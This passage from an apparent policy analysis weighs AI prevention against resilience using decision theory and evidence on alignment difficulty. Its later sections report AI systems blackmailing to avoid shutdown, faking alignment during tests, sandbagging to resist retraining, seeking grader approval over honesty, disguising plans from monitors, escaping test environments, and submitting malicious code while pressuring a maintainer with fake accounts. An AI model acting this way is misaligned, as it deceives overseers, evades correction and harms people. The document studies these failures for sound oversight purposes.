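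It also treats the two programmes as alternatives. With the original values and the adviser's 38 per cent, funding both is worth 68 units, slightly less than the 70 from adding their separate values, because resilience adds no value where prevention has worked. That is still more than either is worth alone, so the break-even probability matters only when there is not enough money, staff or legislative time for both.

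The model also leaves out the time that prevention gives societies to build resilience. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a long moratorium would help societies adapt to lost jobs and new weapons, so e would rise the longer prevention lasted, even if prevention eventually failed.

s and L also depend on each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. If both states consider the catastrophe bad enough relative to the prize for winning, each does best to pause. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same. If they consider it much less bad and are nearly level, both race. When one state is well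 ahead, it may pause while the other sees a chance to overtake it.

A larger L should therefore raise s, provided governments believe the loss would be that large. Evidence that frightens governments would strengthen the case for prevention in two ways, by increasing the loss it is expected to avoid and by improving its chance of success. An adviser's private belief that L is enormous doesn't raise s, because whether governments sign depends on what they believe themselves.

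Alignment research does not appear in the model because it changes h itself. If a research programme lowered h from 38 to 36 per cent, it would save 20 units before any other measure took effect. That is more than the 12 units the adviser expects resilience to save, so even a programme with a small effect on h is worth including in the comparison.

### The asymmetry argument

Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) took a less numerical approach and drew a map of strategies. One axis is Martin's ten-level scale of alignment difficulty, and the other is the time until transformative AI, from under five years to more than twenty. They compare three strategies:

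- Under cooperative development, several companies and governments build AI under regulation and try to get defensive technology into use before dangerous AI spreads. This is the closest of the three to resilience.
- Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to be the first to build aligned AI, and then uses its lead to protect itself and others.
- A global moratorium, as they use the term, can be a large slowdown as well as a halt.

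On their map, cooperative development does best when alignment is easy and there is plenty of time. Strategic advantage becomes more attractive when time is short and alignment is easy or moderately difficult. If alignment is very hard, only a moratorium is viable, unless transformative AI is so far off that cooperation has time to work. They also favour a moratorium when time is extremely short, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to adapt to misuse.

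Unlike the break-even formula, the map accounts for time. But it assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. It leaves out differences in the model's s, although Martin, Bullock and Katzke consider a moratorium the hardest of the three to get adopted. Someone who relies only on the map could campaign for a treaty with almost no chance of success.

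A commenter on the map raised a different objection, which is that each square shows what to do if we know whether alignment is easy or hard, but nobody knows. The commenter argued that because misalignment would be so much worse than an unnecessary halt, even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, unless the halt had a reasonable chance of permanently preventing good AI.

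The authors largely agreed, saying that the map assumes certainty and that a moratorium would look better once they allowed for uncertainty. But they replied that if alignment is feasible, trying for a moratorium and failing could be the worst outcome. A partial halt would slow the most careful developers most, and somebody else might then build a misaligned system before the careful developers had built defences against it.

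In the model, the commenter's argument rests on a large L, and the paper's on a small s and a large f. When L is very large, the fixed amounts in the formula matter little compared with the ratios of f and c to L. With the original s and e and a negligible c, the break-even probability is about 4 per cent if a failed attempt does harm equal to 1 per cent of L, 22 per cent if the harm is 5 per cent of L, and 89 per cent if it is 20 per cent of L. The adviser, at 38 per cent, should stop preferring prevention once the harm of failure passes about 9 per cent of L. The asymmetry argument is therefore sound if a failed moratorium would only waste time and money, but fails if it would make the catastrophe much more likely.

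The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* gives reasons to expect the second. It argues that alignment research would stagnate during a pause, because researchers would have no new systems to test their ideas on, and that progress might resume with a sudden and dangerous jump. Both harms are plausible, but their size depends on how the pause is designed. A pause that allowed research on existing models and capped chip production would reduce them.

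The reply is also weaker because it applies only if alignment is feasible. If alignment is hard, careful developers could not have built aligned defences, so a failed halt would not deprive the world of them. Suppose f is 200, a fifth of the original L. The break-even probability is 97 per cent if that harm occurs whether alignment is easy or hard, but 51 per cent if it occurs only when alignment is easy. The reply still counts against a moratorium with poor prospects, but much less for someone who thinks alignment is probably hard.

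The commenter's exception concerns a moratorium that never ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, another essay on the same forum, observes that some moratoriums end quickly, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, while others become permanent bans. It considers an indefinite pause on AI somewhat plausible and probably harmful overall. If a halt had a 10 per cent chance of never ending, and the lost benefits were worth as much as L, the expected loss from a successful halt would be a tenth of L. That is serious, but because the chance of success is one in five, the adviser should enter only a fiftieth of L. A review date in the treaty would lower that figure further.

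### Choosing without a trusted probability

Some people will reject this exercise because they do not accept any probability that alignment is hard. Decision theory has rules that do not need one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, first tell the decision-maker to discard any option that another matches or beats in every possible situation. With the original values, this rules out doing nothing, because resilience is worth 24 units if alignment is hard and 4 if it is easy. If the adviser can afford both programmes, it also rules out prevention alone, because adding resilience helps whether alignment is hard or easy.

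Suppose there is money for only one. The outcomes, including the losses that remain, are as follows.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | −818 | −18 |
| Resilience | −976 | 4 |

Dominitz and Manski describe three ways to choose between the remaining options. The first is to maximise expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability. The second, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is prevention, because −818 is better than −976. The third, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Prevention falls short by 22 units if alignment is easy, and resilience falls short by 158 if it is hard, so minimax regret also leads to prevention.

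The rules can disagree when the inputs change.

| | Expected value at 38% | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | Prevention | Prevention | Prevention |
| e = 0.15 | Resilience | Prevention | Prevention |
| s = 0.05 | Resilience | Prevention | Resilience |

With only two options and two possible situations, the rules disagree because each implies a different probability that alignment is hard. Minimax regret picks prevention whenever the break-even probability is below 50 per cent, as expected value would for someone who thinks alignment is as likely to be hard as not. Maximin picks prevention whenever the break-even probability is below 100 per cent, as expected value would for someone certain that alignment is hard. A person who adopts either rule to avoid naming a probability still acts as if they had named one, and may find 50 or 100 per cent harder to defend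 than 38 per cent.

Dominitz and Manski do not consider any of the three rules more sensible than the others, but *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economists' climate policy models, finds that maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 versions of climate-economy models from published work, uses probabilities to average over uncertain numbers within each version, and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all of them. The result is faster cuts in emissions. An adviser on AI could do the same with a few rival accounts of how AI will develop, using probabilities within each account but not between them.

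Mengesha recommends a related method called Robust Decision Making, which tests a policy in hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. The table is a very small version of this test. It varies s and e in the break-even formula and keeps the other original values.

| Chance that prevention succeeds | Resilience avoids 2% of L | Resilience avoids 5% of L | Resilience avoids 15% of L |
|---|---|---|---|
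| 5% | 78% | Never | Never |
| 10% | 29% | 46% | Never |
| 20% | 12% | 15% | 44% |
| 40% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Suppose the adviser can say only that hard alignment is between 20 and 60 per cent likely. Across that whole range, prevention is better in five of the twelve cases and resilience is better in four. In the other three, the better choice depends on where in the range the probability falls. The adviser would therefore learn more from finding out whether prevention has a 5 or a 40 per cent chance of success than from narrowing the estimate of alignment difficulty.

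Robust methods still depend on evidence, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much can depend on that decision. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so the regulator must keep both promises at every level of productivity it cannot rule out.

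In Gan's example, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 of the 30 months available if they used all the developer's computing power and were as productive as assumed. The regulator can therefore make both promises only if it can rule out productivity below 57 per cent of the assumed level. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because the developer also needs computing power to build the system.

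Under one policy that meets the standard, a developer does only safety research at first and goes through the normal course of development later. Because computing power grows fourfold a year in the example, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for that development, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. At the lowest safety-research productivity for which this policy meets both the cap and the deadline, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research might be slightly less productive than that, another policy might still meet both limits. If its productivity might be below 57 per cent of the assumed level, no policy could guarantee both, and the regulator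 would have to give up either the cap or the deadline.

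## Deciding in advance which evidence should count

New results will change the adviser's estimates of how hard alignment is and whether prevention can succeed. Some results should change these estimates a lot and others hardly at all. People are bad at judging how much a result should count once they know it, because they look for reasons why it supports what they already thought.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result should count as evidence. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If a result has a 40 per cent chance of appearing when alignment is hard and a 10 per cent chance when it is easy, the ratio is four to one in favour of hard alignment. If the chance is the same in both cases, the ratio is one, and even a striking result should not change anyone's view of how hard alignment is.

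### Two results from the same starting point

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that alignment is hard, which is within the adviser's range of 20 to 60 per cent. Out of 100 imagined worlds, alignment is hard in 30 and easy in 70. The 30 per cent and the other probabilities here are illustrative.

Suppose we start with a 30 per cent chance that alignment is hard, and a new model then behaves well on ordinary tests. The chance of this result is 90 per cent if alignment is easy and 70 per cent if it is hard, since a deceptive system would usually pass too. Out of 100 possible worlds, the model passes in 63 of the 70 where alignment is easy and 21 of the 30 where it is hard. Alignment is hard in 21 of those 84 worlds, so the estimate falls only from 30 to 25 per cent.

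Now suppose researchers find that alignment training carries over to situations very different from those in the training. The chance of this finding is 60 per cent if alignment is easy and 20 per cent if it is hard, so it occurs in 42 easy worlds and 6 hard ones. The estimated probability that alignment is hard therefore falls to 6 in 48, or 12.5 per cent, barely above the break-even probability of about 12 per cent.

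Anyone who would be reassured by good results must accept in advance that the opposite results would worry them. If the model fails the ordinary tests, the estimate rises to 56 per cent, and if the training does not carry over, it rises to 46 per cent.

Repeating a weak test adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten passes would cut the estimate to about 3 per cent if they were independent, but a system that deceives its testers once will probably deceive them all ten times, so the later passes add almost no evidence.

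### Writing predictions down first

Suppose a model cheats on a task and admits it when asked. An optimist can say that its honesty training worked, while a pessimist can say that it cheated despite its training. If each had written down beforehand how likely an admission was if alignment is easy and how likely if it is hard, they could see whether they disagreed about the evidence or only in their prior beliefs.

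A useful prediction describes the observation precisely enough for an outsider to recognise it and gives the observation's probability under each hypothesis. It also has a date and names the person who will judge it.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* helps with choosing the observations because it describes the failures to expect at each level of Martin's scale. At levels 1 to 3, the failures are clumsy. One automated AI researcher tried to get around limits on its computing time and download unauthorised software, because its objective covered finishing research but not the resources it used. It did this even when it risked detection, and people caught it. Quick fixes usually work for faults like this.

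At levels 4 and 5, the sign is a false answer that nobody can check yet, like the hypothetical assistant's answer about the deficit. The essay's example for level 6 is a factory scheduler that produces excellent schedules while secretly studying the factory's network. It ignores chances for small gains until it is sure it can take over more computers, so researchers who test its behaviour find nothing and have to look inside the model.

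A level 7 system also resists retraining. In the essay's example, a chess program secretly aims to keep as many pawns as possible. Whenever training pushes it towards sacrificing them, it makes deliberate mistakes elsewhere, and the training corrects those instead. At levels 8 to 10, a sharp left turn shows that earlier progress on weaker systems was illusory.

The table restates these descriptions as predictions. The middle columns give invented probabilities of each observation if alignment is easy, as the optimist believes, or hard, as the pessimist believes. The last two columns apply these probabilities to the engineer and the campaigner.

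| Observation | What an optimist expects | What a pessimist expects | Engineer's 15% becomes | Campaigner's 72% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model behaves well on ordinary tests | Almost always (90%) | Usually, even if it is deceptive (70%) | 12% | 67% |
| A quick fix removes a crude fault, which stays away in the next model | Usually (80%) | Half the time (50%) | 10% | 62% |
| Inspectors find a hidden aim that another team planted in a model | More often than not (60%) | Sometimes (30%) | 8% | 56% |
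| Alignment training carries over to very different situations | More often than not (60%) | Rarely (20%) | 6% | 46% |
| A model is accurate when people can check and misleading when they can't | Sometimes (30%) | More often than not (60%) | 26% | 84% |
| Researchers catch a model hiding a long-term aim that nobody gave it | Rarely (10%) | Sometimes (30%) | 35% | 89% |
| Researchers catch a model sabotaging its own performance to resist retraining | Almost never (5%) | Rarely (20%) | 41% | 91% |
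| A safety method that worked on several generations of models suddenly fails on the next | Rarely (10%) | Half the time (50%) | 47% | 93% |

The first four findings should reassure the campaigner, and the last four should alarm the engineer. One strong result against either person's view would bring that person close to even odds.

Catching a model with a hidden aim would show that simple feedback is not enough, but it would not prove that alignment is hard, because better oversight and interpretability might still arrive in time. The sudden failure of a proven method gets a higher ratio because it suggests that lessons from weaker systems do not carry over at all. Searching for a hidden aim and finding none is only as reassuring as a pass on ordinary tests, since the chances are again 90 and 70 per cent.

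### Evidence about the speed of research

Some findings should affect the adviser's decision even though they are not evidence of how difficult alignment itself is. The most important of these are about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faster progress makes it more likely that alignment techniques will come too late, and it leaves less time to prepare hospitals or negotiate a treaty.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how well the company's agents do research tasks without human help. Their estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training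 runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such figures to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. At an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks imply that AI can do tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage in practice, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents manage. This is a strong objection to using benchmark charts to predict when superintelligence will arrive. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI is getting better at research, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

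METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining the pace of progress there. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR's main index gave 1.9, but that fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The difference arose either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

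METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that progress comes from computing power and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow four to nine times, the square of that figure. New ideas also get harder to find, which brings her estimate to about tenfold.

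That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already objected in May to an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated from Anthropic's code output that its researchers were getting more than twice as much done, and some of his colleagues disputed even that figure.

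The main criticism of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that outsiders cannot check it. METR says in the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *Lines of Defense for Transformative AI*, Fae Initiative (2026) points to outside research in which frontier agents still struggled with open-ended AI research.

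The finding seems to have surprised the people who made it, which is one reason to take it seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because Greenblatt gave numbers, anyone can see that METR's main estimate is well above them.

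The adviser could plan for progress at 1.4 to 1.9 times the old pace, a range based on the published index. A capability that would have taken two years to arrive would then take about 13 to 17 months. An 18-month programme to secure hospitals would have finished six months early at the old pace, but would now finish too late even at the low end of the range. If AI speeds up alignment research equally, however, alignment techniques may lag no further behind capabilities than before. The adviser should therefore also ask developers for their agents' success rates on alignment work.

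### Evidence about attackers and inspectors

The offence-defence balance affects how much limits on access are worth, especially if alignment is easy. One useful measure compares how long attackers take to turn a published fix into a working attack (under two days in the Firefox tests) with how long hospitals take to install the fix. If hospitals can install fixes before attackers can exploit them, the case for restricting models becomes weaker. If hospitals fall further behind despite more money, a longer adaptation buffer is worth more.

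Progress in verifying agreements affects whether prevention would succeed. Suppose American and Chinese inspectors hold a trial search for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. If success raised the adviser's estimate that inspectors would detect a violation in time from 70 to 90 per cent, the chance that MIRI's treaty would work once adopted would rise only from 20 to 25 per cent. If failure lowered the estimate to 30 per cent, that chance would fall to 8 per cent, and the break-even probability would rise to about 36 per cent, close to the adviser's own estimate of 38. The trial could therefore nearly reverse the decision, even though it has nothing to do with alignment. It would be worth funding before much is spent on the treaty.

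### How people misread the evidence

The most common mistake is to treat every result as support for one's own view. Fae Initiative describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some experts blame poor security engineering, which fits the view that ordinary precautions are enough. Someone who expects alignment to be hard can cite the breakout itself as evidence. Neither should change their view much until somebody establishes whether the agents tried to conceal what they were doing, because concealment would point to a higher level on Martin's scale.

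A written threshold does not prevent this if the interested party also decides whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that Anthropic would meet it if capabilities improved twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI was a plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its work, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a larger speedup plausible in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. An outside judge would have less reason than Anthropic to favor an estimate just below 2.

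Another mistake is to trust tests that models recognise as tests. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a goal above all else. The model reasoned that it had to be deployed to do so, so it chose the answer that would get it through testing and planned to pursue the goal afterwards. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* notes that Apollo constructed this situation and left out many ordinary safeguards, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

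If a deceptive system recognised every test, it would pass as often as an aligned one. The likelihood ratio would be one, and the 30 per cent estimate would not change however many tests the system passed. Testers can reduce the problem by also monitoring the model in ordinary use, where it is less likely to take the situation for a test. They should treat a large difference between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use as a bad result, even if its test scores are excellent.

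At levels 8 to 10, the first unmistakable failure may also be irreversible, so an adviser who waits for proof may act too late. The adviser has to decide beforehand which weaker signs would be enough to justify acting.

Even those signs can arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. In that time, developers working at twice the old pace would have made almost eight months' worth of progress. If confirming a warning takes four months and passing a law takes a year, the adviser needs a threshold that models will cross at least 16 months before they become dangerous.

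## Reading the experiments on alignment difficulty

Several experiments published in 2026 are relevant to the adviser's estimate of a 38 per cent chance that alignment is hard. Some are encouraging and others are worrying, but most should change the estimate less than their headlines suggest. They all concern present models. The probabilities used to weigh them are again invented, so readers can replace any they find unreasonable and see what changes.

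### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put AI models into fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three staged situations, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of one.

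| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. Training on examples in which the model only advises a person facing a dilemma changed how it acted in the tests, where it faces the dilemma itself and acts through software tools. This training used one twenty-eighth as much text as training on near-copies of the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of automated audits.

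Training a model on near-copies of a test can produce a misleading score. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on near-copies. When a developer reports a misbehavior rate near zero, the adviser should therefore ask how closely the training resembled the test.

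Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

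The results also depended on details that nobody fully understands. Claude rewrote the answers in the advice examples to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good conduct may have depended partly on being cast as the character Claude. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models. The models' initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but they might still have recognised a staged dilemma as a test.

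In December, Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, gave a less favourable account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and found that the obvious one barely worked, so their success shows that training can carry over, but not how often it does. Lindsey's account of what usually happens matters more to an adviser who wants to know how the next model will turn out.

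Clear evidence that alignment training carries over to very different situations would cut the adviser's estimate that alignment is hard from 38 to 17 per cent, assuming, as earlier, that such evidence has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if alignment is easy and 20 per cent if it is hard. *Teaching Claude Why* provides only part of that evidence. The advice training almost eliminated the misbehaviour, but it dealt with ethical dilemmas, as the tests did. The documents and stories were much less like the tests, but the blackmail rate after training on them was still 19 per cent. If such a result had a 60 per cent chance of appearing when alignment is easy and 40 per cent when it is hard, the estimate would fall to 29 per cent. Lindsey's account is somewhat more likely if alignment is hard, say 65 per cent against 50, which would raise the estimate to 35 per cent.

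### AI agents as alignment researchers

Many hopes for solving alignment depend on AI doing the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and invented facts. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted it for scoring, then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

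Chen and colleagues made it hard to win by cheating. The agents scored zero unless they improved on every one of three to five benchmarks. They never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from them until the end. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

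The comparison with people favoured the agents. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers had worked on, but the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure and entered the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the average human idea closed 20 per cent. However, Anthropic says the best agent method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

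The side effects are also uncertain. A check on general ability could miss a fall of 11 points or more, and the small models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer.

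Another trial came closer to the real task of having an AI align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, so the trial is weak evidence on whether an AI could align a far more capable one.

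All of this work had a score to aim at. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the most important questions have no such score, and that AI agents doing research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe without intending to deceive them. Someone has to combine many separate findings into one judgement of how safe the next system is. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so that judgement can be badly wrong even if no single finding is, as the paper's online version explains.

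People may not catch the mistakes either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, where a single run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly or improved a number that had little to do with the original question.

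The best measurement so far of models' research judgement is discouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and found that Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored at about chance.

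With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Random guessing would get at least 60 per cent right about one time in 25, so even the best result might have been luck. Nor does a score slightly below half mean that a model prefers bad research. People also disagreed with the experts on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Still, models improved greatly at mathematics and programming over the same months, and these scores show no similar improvement.

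The adviser's estimate depends partly on whether techniques for levels 4 to 7 of Martin's scale arrive in time. If automated research cut the chance that they arrive late from 40 to 35 per cent, the original estimate of 38 per cent would fall to 36. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the agents worked on failures that benchmarks can already detect, most of which are nearer the easy end of the scale, and similar agents are speeding up the development of more capable systems. It is reasonable to leave the running estimate at 35 per cent and to fund research on judging safety work, which is now the scarcer skill.

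### Models that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding answers that a grader, usually automated, scores highly. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader will score highly and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of these it learned.

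Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model puts its grader's preferences ahead of its users'. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set implied that the grader preferred one style of programming and the users preferred another, and the second set implied the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was giving the grader's preferences more weight than the users'. Putting the claim in a prompt would have worked less well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test.

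They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability. In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it then needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With the roles reversed, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. In both cases it usually did what the grader rewarded rather than what the leadership wanted. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

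The measurement seems sound. Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to each flatter one party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the correct party every time. Another model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, followed the grader far more than the same model without that training, with an average gap of 86 points instead of 33.

The result's implications for models in public use are less certain. The o3 versions had received no safety training, and the growing pull towards the grader appeared on only some tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous programmer vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on a different model, the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One person's attempt on one open model cannot overturn the original finding,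 but it suggests that this kind of training does not automatically produce the effect.

Varied training is a plausible explanation of why the habit might spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion from a simple model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

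Suppose a developer rewards 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind earns about 1,000 rewards. With a thousand kinds, it earns about ten. A habit of working out what the grader wants can earn all 10,000 in either case, so variety increases its advantage over narrow tricks.

Sincerely trying to do what the user wants is also a general habit, and it earns the same rewards wherever the grader judges correctly. Reward-seeking does better only where the grader rewards something nobody intended. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four environments with deliberate loopholes and found that they often learned to exploit them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely misbehave in ways such as writing a test's expected answers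 into their code, although this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent.

This complicates a recommendation from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that more varied safety training helped good behaviour generalise. Variety probably strengthens whichever general habit scores best, so it helps when the graders are accurate but is risky when they are not. Funding work to find and correct bad graders is therefore likely to be useful under either account.

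If a growing pull towards the grader had a 70 per cent chance of appearing when alignment is hard and a 50 per cent chance when it is easy, the adviser's estimate that alignment is hard would rise from 35 to 43 per cent. The failure on Olmo would lower it to about 40 per cent.

The finding also makes good test results less informative. In their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may score well on alignment tests because it seeks the graders' approval. On the earlier assumption that 70 per cent of models pass ordinary tests if alignment is hard, a pass would have lowered the estimated probability that alignment is hard from 40 per cent to 34. If reward-seeking raises that pass rate to 85 per cent, a pass lowers the estimate only to 39.

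Researchers cannot always tell from a model's written reasoning whether it thinks it is in a test. Researchers at OpenAI struggled to do so because, by the end of capability training, a model's reasoning about its graders could become very elaborate. They also found that the model could correctly recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly which behaviour the test rewarded.

### The attack on a real software project

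The most serious incident of the year happened in July, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

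In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI reports replaying the scenario to check whether the model attacked because it thought everything was part of an exercise. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. The model seems to have put finishing its task above its own judgment of what is right, as the late version of o3 did with its promise, but it may also not have believed what it was told about the target.

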